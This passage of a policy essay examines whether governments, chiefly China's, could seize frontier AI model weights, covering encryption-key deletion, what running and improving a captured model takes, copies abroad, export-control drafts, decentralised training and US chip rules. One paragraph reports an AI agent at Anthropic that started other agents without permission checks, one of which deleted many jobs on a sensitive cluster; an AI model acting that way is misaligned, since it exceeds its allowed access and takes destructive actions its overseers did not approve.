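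No leading American developer seems to be close to level 5. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below (as reported in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made these assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

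Anthropic's own account is similar, though. In its February 2026 risk report, the company claims protection against most non-state attackers but explicitly excludes both state programmes that target it and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the next edition, the company admits that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

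*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

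RAND's levels concern thieves, who usually have to hide. A government that seizes a site on its own territory can bring as many specialists as it likes, keep the machines for months and question the staff. A company that can't keep its weights from foreign hackers would probably not keep them from its own government for long. But hackers have an advantage over the police, because the victim may not notice the theft and so destroys nothing. A government that wants only the weights might do better to copy them quietly, through an insider or a secret legal demand, than to raid the building.

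### Destroying the keys first

Overwriting several terabytes across many drives takes hours, but destroying an encryption key takes moments and immediately makes every copy locked with it useless, including any the police have already taken. The only obstacle may be the key service's own rules. Amazon's service normally makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key, because many companies would otherwise delete keys they still need.

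A developer might well have enough warning to delete its keys, because requests and orders usually come before force. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline in less than seven hours, and a developer that had prepared to delete its keys could presumably act as fast. A government that wants the weights therefore has a reason to use force without first making a request or issuing an order.

Deleting a model to keep it from the government would cost the developer a lot of money. Suppose the model is worth 100 billion yuan to its owner, and the owner thinks it has a one in five chance of getting it back after a seizure (both figures are invented). Deleting the only copy would forfeit 20 billion yuan of expected value, plus any compensation for the model, and earn the company nothing. The employee who deletes it may also go to prison. Most shareholders would not accept keeping the model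 from the government as a good enough reason to delete it.

Deletion makes more sense for a developer whose managers think the government would do something terrible with the model, or for one that has a safe copy elsewhere. A developer with a safe copy would lose only the local one, so its threat to delete is easier to believe. However, deletion would help a government that simply wanted the model gone.

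### The chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Governments and companies have already considered how to keep a valuable asset from an invader. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, a Bloomberg report from May 2024, quotes people who say both companies have ways to disable the most advanced of these machines if China invades Taiwan. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* adds that ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely, and that the Netherlands has run simulations of an invasion. The sources were anonymous, and the ability to disable the machines has not been tested in a war.

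The Taiwanese case resembles an AI developer's because the invader could hold the factory and still make no advanced chips. But the people who would disable the machines, ASML's staff in the Netherlands, are out of Beijing's reach, and their own government wants them to be able to do it. A Chinese developer that locked Beijing out of its model would be breaking Chinese law, and its managers and their families would be in China. To be in ASML's position, the developer would have to give someone abroad real control over its keys well before any dispute, and Beijing would probably treat that as a provocation.

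An invader with enough time and skilled engineers might repair a disabled chipmaking machine, but could not recover encrypted weights without the key. An AI developer can also keep a copy of its weights on a drive in another country, while TSMC has no comparable way to back up a factory.

### What running the model takes

Now suppose that the government has a readable file. To use it, the government also needs:

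- a description of how the parts of the model fit together
- the tokeniser, a program that turns text into the numbered pieces the model works with
- serving software, which spreads the calculation over many chips and handles thousands of users at a time.

The machines that were running the model normally hold the software needed to run it as well as the weights, so a government that captures them in a readable state gets both. If it has only the weights, a competent team could probably adapt the free software that people already use for open-weight models. This would take longer if the model had an unusual design or had to be moved to another maker's chips.

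A state that seizes a model's weights may not get its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and that its filters against dangerous requests are separate from those weights. A government that took only Fable's weights would therefore have a model closer to Mythos. An intelligence agency might prefer that, but the model would be poorly suited to public use.

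Claude Gov already runs on classified systems without Anthropic monitoring it, but Anthropic helped deliver it in an orderly way, and a raid would be much more chaotic. Even a cluster's owners can have trouble controlling it. At Anthropic, old instructions that nobody had revisited led an AI agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a very sensitive cluster. A state that seized a cluster would take over any instructions like these with nobody to warn it about them.

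### What improving it takes

A government that could run a captured model but not improve it would have a competitive model only for a while. Leading American companies are seldom far ahead of one another, and Amodei wrote in November that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, competitors would overtake even the best captured model within about a year. The model might still be useful for translation or writing code, but it would no longer give the government an advantage over its rivals.

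To make the next model, the government would need the training code, the data, the records of what the developer had already tried, and the judgement of the people who chose which experiments to run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this know-how, which is spread over code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and can't be put in a single file. A raid on a data centre would miss much of it. Searching the offices as well would yield more, since the code and messages are on computers there, but the reasons behind many decisions may never have been written down.

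RAND is concerned that know-how leaks easily. A short conversation or a glance at a screen is enough to pass some of it on. This helps a government that wants a particular technique. A government that needs the whole method benefits less, because it won't know which questions to ask.

The need for people may also be shrinking. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, a captured model could do much of the work of engineers who refused to work for the government, and seizure would become more attractive just as the models became more dangerous. The government would still need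 enough chips, and it would have to trust code written by a model trained by the company it had raided.

### Compelled engineers and rival labs

People who think controlling the territory is enough argue that the state can force the engineers to work. China's draft mobilisation law would let the state call up people with special technical skills, and most people with families will do their old job rather than go to prison.

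There is some historical evidence that experts can do good technical work under coercion. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, one of the better Soviet bombers of the Second World War, while he was a prisoner of the secret police. But his captors could easily check whether an aeroplane flew. Most ideas in AI research fail even when researchers try hard, so an official would struggle to tell an honest failure from a case where someone had withheld a good idea. Orders are therefore likely to work well for keeping a service running, where faults show up within minutes, but much less well for research.

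The other answer, which seems to me more convincing, is to give the model to a rival lab. Alibaba's engineers already know how to train and serve large models, and no one would have to threaten them to get them interested in DeepSeek's unpublished work. The rival would lack the original team's experience, but it could use whatever helped its own next model and wouldn't have to continue DeepSeek's line. However, its best people would spend months studying someone else's system instead of improving their own, and other developers would learn that the state might hand their work to a competitor.

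Before seizing anything, a government could test how much a rival could achieve. It could give an experienced team the weights, code and data of a model the team had never worked on, and forbid contact with the people who built it. It would measure how soon the service ran as reliably as before, and whether after six months the team had improved the model as much as its original developer had. Outsiders have been running and adapting open-weight models for years, so the service would probably be up within weeks. The six-month result is much harder to guess, and a government that cares about the next model would need it before deciding on a raid.

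## Whether copies put a model beyond the state's reach

A government that recovers a readable copy of a model in a raid may not have the only one. If the developer has another copy abroad, both the developer and the state will have the model. The state can confirm that its own copy works by running it, but it can't confirm that no other copies exist, because searching one building doesn't show what is stored in buildings it hasn't searched.

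### The arithmetic of copying

The numbers in a weights file are also called parameters. Take a model with one trillion of them, each stored in one byte. The file is then one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second and a byte is 8 bits, so copying the file takes

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the size of the file and both times.

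Running the model takes more equipment, but not a data centre. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the file fits with 128 gigabytes to spare. The serving software uses some of that space, and the chips use the rest to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. If each long conversation took 4 gigabytes (an invented figure), the server could handle at most 32 at once.

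One server is close to the minimum needed to run a model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A medium-sized company, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency can afford that.

### What a copy doesn't provide

At 32 conversations per server, serving a million people at once would take 31,250 servers, or 250,000 chips. Large operators serve many more people per chip by spreading one copy of the model over more chips, which leaves more memory for users. But even with a tenfold improvement, the developer would still need 25,000 chips, which together have roughly a third of the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger.

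Training a successor is even harder. China's draft export rules, published in October 2026, use 10²⁶ calculations as one mark of a leading model. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a server with eight chips would need almost 1,000 years to do that many, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about a month. Neither figure includes the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

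A developer that lost its data centres but kept a copy of the weights could keep using its model for a few demanding jobs, such as research or hacking. It could not run its public service or train its next model unless somebody lent it machines.

### The Pirate Bay and Ukraine's state records

On 31 May 2006, Swedish police raided a hosting company in Stockholm and took the servers of The Pirate Bay, a website that helped people share films and music, mostly without the copyright holders' permission. They also took machines belonging to the company's other customers, many of whom had nothing to do with the site. The Pirate Bay was back online within three days, at first from the Netherlands, because one of its founders had copied its data just before the police took the servers.

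The site could recover so quickly because it only kept an index of films stored on its users' computers. In 2012 somebody compressed more than 1.6 million of its links into a file of about 90 megabytes. The trillion-parameter model is about 11,000 times larger, but the bigger difference is in the computing power needed. A modest set of ordinary servers could run The Pirate Bay for millions of visitors, but couldn't run a frontier model for nearly as many.

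Ukraine moved much more data in 2022. Its laws had required many state records to stay on servers inside the country, but parliament relaxed them a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ministries then moved property registers, tax records and other files to foreign data centres run by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. By the end of the year Amazon alone had taken in more than 10 petabytes, as much data as more than 10,000 copies of the one-terabyte model. A Ukrainian government data centre was among Russia's early missile targets, but destroying it would not have destroyed the records already abroad.

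Besides storage, the cloud companies supplied Ukraine with machines to run government services, much of it free of charge, and Ukrainian officials kept the records up to date. The host governments were friendly. A Chinese developer would probably have to pay for its machines, and it would need a host that didn't want to take the model for itself. Herd's general objection to moving abroad is that the host might want the model too.

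Ukraine changed its own law to let the data leave. A Chinese developer trying to put its model out of Beijing's reach would also be in the opposite legal position, because it would be acting against the government that writes the law and controls the border.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the extreme case, because the developer lets anyone download a copy. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish their weights. If the Chinese government seized Z.ai, everyone who had downloaded its GLM-5.2 model would still have it. The government could make Chinese websites remove the file, but it has no such power over foreign websites or drives in other countries.

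A government that wanted to obtain GLM-5.2 would also gain little from seizure, since its agencies can download the model like anyone else. Seizure could shut down Z.ai's own service, but other companies could keep offering the same model.

Publication also solves the problem of compute, because each user or hosting company supplies its own chips. Webster thinks this is part of the attraction for Chinese start-ups, whose limited supply of chips makes it hard to serve all their users while training the next model. Publishing the weights attracts attention, investment and staff, while other people pay for much of the inference.

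Many users of Chinese open-weight models are American. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, found that American companies on its platform used these models for more than 30 per cent of their tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) every week from February to July 2026, with a peak of 46 per cent. The figures appear in an article in 科技日报 (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, which argued against American restrictions on the models. The share across American business is likely to be lower, because OpenRouter's users are probably more interested in cheap models than most companies are. A raid in Beijing would not interrupt requests answered by machines outside China.

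Seizure can still affect the next model. Outsiders can adapt GLM-5.2, but they can't get its successor from the published file. A government that took over Z.ai would get any unreleased models and could decide whether the company ever published weights again. It could also lose the next model if the researchers left, as Triolo fears. Foreign users would then gradually fall behind without new versions.

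### Beijing's discussions in the summer of 2026

A government can't withdraw model weights once they are published, but it can stop companies from publishing new ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

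According to one source, officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting companies on its proposals.

Chinese legal experts had already suggested a three-tier system at a round table in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be restricted to use within China.

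Webster considered the same question in August and concluded that Beijing had not decided. Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" in a July speech, which some people took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in that speech, and that Chinese policy has long insisted on having these alongside openness. He has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

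He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds. Anyone who used an open model to organise a revolt would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and watch what they post. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change their minds, though it had not done so by August. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, quoted by Shen (2026), likewise expects that Beijing may decide leading models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

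Webster's reading seems right to me, and what Beijing did in October fits it well.

### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The example model, with one trillion parameters, would fall below that threshold.

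玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from an account linked to the state broadcaster, lists two more thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations and a place among the world's ten most capable models. It doesn't specify whether a model has to meet one of these tests or all of them. It adds that the draft would ban the export of any model trained on the state's "core data", however small.

Other models are treated differently depending on how they reach foreigners. The table combines the announcement, the explainer and the commerce ministry's explanations in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

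| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but can get an automatic licence |
| Restricted model installed on other machines abroad | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
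| Restricted model used through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Model trained on core state data | Export banned |

The draft applies when restricted technology moves from China to another country, so it does not cover ordinary use by foreigners. Washington's order to Anthropic in June, by contrast, treated use by foreigners as needing an export licence.

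The draft is milder than the July reports suggested, at least for open-weight models and for companies' own data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding internationally while officials see more of what they transfer. But a company has to apply even for an automatic licence, so officials learn in advance which model is leaving and where it is going. If they later decided a model was too dangerous to publish, they could stop making the licence automatic, but they would need to do so before the release, because no licence rule can recall the file once it is published.

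The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October and must keep doing so until the final list takes effect. The requirement also applies when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, so a developer can't avoid it by selling itself to a company abroad.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had both registered within a week or so. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the broadcaster's account that companies can continue their commercial work "as usual". MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, 2026). Beijing therefore already has a say over part of MiniMax's next generation of models, though it has taken nothing from the company.

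### How quickly a copy loses value

People who think controlling territory is enough to control a model can reply that a surviving copy wouldn't matter for long. At the current pace, competitors would overtake a seized model within about a year. They would overtake an escaped copy too, because its holder would have no cluster on which to train a better model.

Suppose a state seizes a developer's best model when it is nine months ahead of the best open-weight model (an invented figure), but a copy survives abroad. If open-weight developers keep up their pace, anyone will be able to download an equally good model nine months later. The copy will then have very little commercial value, and the state's failure to keep the model from others will matter much less.

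The commerce ministry has promised to take technologies off the export list once they are no longer advanced (CCTV News, 2026).

How much the ageing matters depends on what the copy is used for. A model that translates well today will translate just as well in five years. One that finds weaknesses in software is most dangerous at first, before defenders have similar tools and have fixed the flaws it can find, though a hospital that never updates its systems might still be vulnerable years later. If a government seized a model to prevent cyberattacks, a copy that loses its value in nine months could still do most of its damage in the first few weeks.

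The nine-month figure also depends on other developers continuing to publish their models. If China and the United States both kept their newest models closed, the best downloadable model would improve more slowly, and an old copy would keep its advantage for longer. Strict export controls would make new leaks less likely, but any copy that did leak would be more valuable.

Faster research would have the opposite effect. If the speed-up Cotra expects were tenfold for every developer that still had its data centres, those developers could close a nine-month lead in under a month, and a company left with only a copy of its model would then fall behind.

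### Punishing the people who use a copy

The state can also act against the developer's owners and staff in Hangzhou, and against their homes, savings and other businesses, even if it cannot reach a copy on a drive in Singapore.

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded by Chinese entrepreneurs. Sources told Reuters that officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

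The existing fines seem badly suited to a developer that sends its model abroad for safekeeping. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, a law firm's guide from 2023, puts the fine for exporting restricted technology without approval at one to five times the illegal income. A company that stored a copy abroad might earn nothing from it. The guide also mentions possible criminal liability, which would worry managers more. Making leaks a national security offence, as officials discussed in July, would largely solve this problem.

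Punishing the people behind a service doesn't always stop it. A Swedish court convicted four men connected with The Pirate Bay in 2009, and three of them later went to prison. Police raided the site again in December 2014, and it stayed offline for about seven weeks, much longer than after the first raid. It then came back, and it was cheap enough to run that others could take over.

A large AI service would be easier to stop through pressure on its suppliers and staff, because it needs thousands of chips, a landlord, a bank account and engineers who are willing to work openly. Losing any of these could be enough to shut it down. A cloud company that also does business in China might refuse to host a model that China wanted shut down, even if the company's own government had no objection.

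Punishment works much less well against a few people who use the model secretly, since officials have to discover them first. It hardly works at all against foreigners who downloaded published weights, though their own governments could discourage them. In July, Senator Tom Cotton asked the US commerce secretary to stop every company that does business with the American government from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a rule could lead many firms to switch models, but it wouldn't remove the files from their drives.

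Few Chinese engineers would keep a forbidden copy abroad for money, because they would be risking prison for something that might be worth little in a year. An engineer already planning to leave the country for good might weigh the risk differently, as might one working for a foreign intelligence service, which would want the model most in the first few months.

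## Whether training and service can move to scattered or foreign machines

A developer that has lost its data centres but kept its weights needs other chips. It could prepare by spreading its computing over so many places that no single raid would stop it, or by using machines in another country. Both are much easier for running a finished model than for training a new one.

### Why training usually stays in one place

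At each step of training, the chips work through a batch of data and calculate how much each weight should change. Researchers call these proposed changes gradients. The developer runs several copies of the model at once, each spread over many chips and working on different data. After each step, the copies exchange gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps their weights identical.

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists the assumptions behind conventional training: fast links in a known layout, chips of the same kind, and reliable hardware that the operator owns. The chips can exchange data several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and they sit idle if the links are slow.

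Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an extreme case in which machines exchange full gradients after every training step over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) would then take about 5,000 years.

### Merging less often

In low-communication training, sites exchange results less often. In the best-known version, DiLoCo, every site starts with a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights, update the model with that average and start again. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of machines trained a small model this way as well as if they had exchanged results at every step, with 500 times less communication.

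A model with one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that much over a 100-gigabit link takes

2,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds and each exchange of data between sites takes 160. If the sites exchange data after every step, the machines are idle for 160 of every 170 seconds, or about 94 per cent of the time. If they exchange data after every 500 steps, which take 5,000 seconds, the machines are idle for 160 of every 5,160 seconds, or about 3 per cent of the time.

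This is too pessimistic in some ways. Sites can compress the changes before sending them, and they can send one part of the model while still training the rest. But the example also leaves out several problems:

- A site has to receive changes as well as send them, and every site waits for the slowest one.
- Merging rarely makes training less efficient. Later measurements were less favourable than the original ones: by Epoch AI's account, going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the same result would take about six times as much calculation.
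- Each site must hold the whole model, a limit that *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) tries to remove.

The memory limit matters a lot for very small sites because training takes much more memory than inference. During training, the chips also store gradients and other working figures for every weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model. That would fill at least 15 of the eight-chip servers, each of which can run the one-byte version by itself.

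### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that the method works over the internet by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes, so they were computing about 84 per cent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a small Chinese model trained with a similar amount of compute.

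The table lists some of the largest runs and tests since then, from Epoch AI, *Covenant-72B* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

| Run | Parameters (billions) | Machines | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia test, 2025 | 340 | Two data centres 1,000 km apart | Training |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 | Anyone could join over the internet | Training from scratch |
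| Consilience, begun 2025 | 40 | Approved participants over the internet | Training from scratch |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 | More than 800 machines or groups of machines | Improving an existing model |
| Pluralis volunteer run, 2025 | 7.5 | Volunteers' machines | Training from scratch |

*Covenant-72B* reports that its model achieved results competitive with those of older open models trained in single clusters, such as Meta's Llama family. In December 2025, the network that was training the model had about a three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre.

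Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen because, although the technical problems look solvable, such projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

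At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's could train a model at the late-2025 frontier. But Bitcoin miners earn bitcoins, so someone would have to pay the owners of AI chips about as well.

### Several large sites with one owner

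*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates these community projects from large companies that train one model across several of their own sites. The companies are much further ahead. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Microsoft plans to link large sites in different regions.

Epoch AI has analysed a much larger hypothetical version, with 23 data centres near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. They would have 10 gigawatts of power in total and be connected by a 4,800 km ring of new fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits a second, 60,000 times as much as the link in the example above. The sites could then exchange gradients after every step in under a quarter of a second, compared with about five seconds of calculation per step, so they would not need low-communication training. The network would cost about $410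 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough electricity, because long links can fail and every location needs its own permits. A developer worried about seizure might accept those drawbacks, but its sites wouldn't be hard to find. Even the smallest of the 23 would use 300 MW, well above what Huawei's campus at Horinger uses now, and connecting them would require digging trenches for the fibre.

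Outside analysts can already map sites like these in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 operators, building by building. The Chinese government can get the same information by asking its grid companies.

Spreading training across several sites does change how much each raid achieves. Suppose a developer trains one model across eight sites with DiLoCo, and police close one of them. The other seven can continue from the last merged version, because the method tolerates machines dropping out. To stop the training, the police have to close all eight sites or cut enough of the links between them. A government that coordinates its raids could still close all eight on the same morning. Obtaining the weights becomes easier, because every site holds a complete copy and the police need only one that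 they can read.

### Thousands of small sites

Small sites are harder for a government to deal with, but they are much less useful for frontier training. Matching Horinger's computing capacity would take about 10,000 servers with eight H100 chips each. A developer would need to own that many servers in scattered places, or persuade thousands of strangers to lend theirs.

A training run that depends on strangers can't be very secret. Anyone could take part in Covenant-72B, presumably including government employees. Officials might easily find the project but still be unable to stop participants in other countries.

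Splitting the model between participants avoids the memory limit. In the run organised by Pluralis, each machine held only some of the model's layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further, with a design for training and inference in which nobody assembles the full weights. Police who seized one participant's machine would have only a fragment of the model, but the developer would also have no complete file to take abroad and would depend on the network to run the model.

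Frontier companies have little reason to train on scattered machines, because their own data centres are more efficient. A developer expecting a raid would have a reason, but it would have to build and test the network before the dispute began, and then progress more slowly than competitors using normal clusters. I find it hard to imagine a company doing this for a frontier model in the next few years. Epoch AI, however, expects scattered projects to produce useful models that lag the frontier, and points out that rules enforced only at large data centres would miss them.

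### Why inference spreads more easily

A server that has the weights can answer a question without communicating with servers at other sites. A developer can therefore spread inference over hundreds of sites with ordinary internet connections, and losing one site only reduces the number of users the developer can serve.

Part of training now resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The machines making the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't need to stay synchronised with the machines adjusting the weights. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, using about four times as much compute to make attempts as to adjust weights.

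Epoch AI expects work of this kind, along with the production of artificial data, to use much of the compute in very large future runs. Closing a developer's biggest cluster would then stop a smaller share of its work than it would have in the past. But the machines that adjust the weights are still easiest to run in one place, and if officials close that site, the other machines stop receiving updated weights.

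Running a model at scattered sites also creates a security problem for a developer that keeps its weights private, because every site needs a copy that a landlord, thief or police officer might access. Developers that publish their weights don't have this problem. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a way to spread.

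### How much Chinese developers run abroad

Chinese developers have a lot of computing outside China, mainly because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country. Nobody has a good figure for the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and its main finding is how wide that range is. The Russian news site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is about the capacity of OpenAI's whole campus at Abilene, or 12 times that of Horinger.

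Individual deals are better documented. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install 36,000 B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia (w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*, 2026). Aolani said at the time that it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of that deal was still a plan.

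Chinese companies also invest in their own sites. Thailand approved a $24.8 billion project this year to add servers for ByteDance's TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

Some of these machines train models as well as run them. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law.

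Chinese police have no authority in Malaysia, so if Beijing seized ByteDance's data centres in China, chips in Johor could keep running a model already there, and perhaps keep training it. But officials could order the managers in China to close the account or send a copy of the weights back to China, just as they could order them to hand over encryption keys kept abroad.

Herd's objection to moving abroad implies that the company would also need Malaysia's goodwill. It would need the American government's goodwill too, because that government controls the supply of chips.

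### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, used that power on 19 November to issue a new rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies computing that exceeds 12 million points on an official performance scale. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few for frontier training.

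The rule also covers scattered computing. It adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and work as a unified whole, so a Chinese developer can't stay under the limit by renting 500 chips at each of 20 connected sites. A subsidiary in Singapore doesn't get around the rule either, because the test is where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had already applied that test to direct chip exports in May. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

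BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing controls by using machines in third countries. It puts pressure on the owners who rent out those machines, because they need more American chips, but it doesn't give the US government the machines or any weights on them.

The rule had effects within days. Yicai Global reports that Nvidia told its partners to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that lenders delayed loans to a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's next flagship model is also late, though partly because American companies have made it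 harder to train on their models' answers.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips next year. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying them to Chinese suppliers (AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

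It may also make Chinese developers easier for their own government to control. Chinese police can seize a Huawei chip that Tencent buys for a data centre in China, but not a chip it would have rented in Japan. Domestic chips won't fully replace the rented ones, because Chinese chipmakers can't keep up with demand and cloud companies expect to invest less overall. Chinese developers could end up with a larger share of their computing inside China but less computing in total than they would otherwise have had.

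### The traces that scattered computing leaves

People who think controlling the territory is enough can reply that a developer still has to obtain chips, sign power contracts, pay landlords and employ engineers, which leaves investigators with records to examine or people to question. The New York Times, in a report relayed by The Business Times, identified the company and the Malaysian data centre that were running Nvidia chips for Alibaba. This shows that even journalists, who have no power to demand documents, can sometimes connect a developer to rented machines.

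Such traces can be incomplete, as chip smuggling into China suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total was 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing in China. If that is right, more than half of the smuggled computing left no public trace.

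Rented chips are even harder to count from outside, because they never cross a border and a Chinese customer can look like any other. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses rented machines unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

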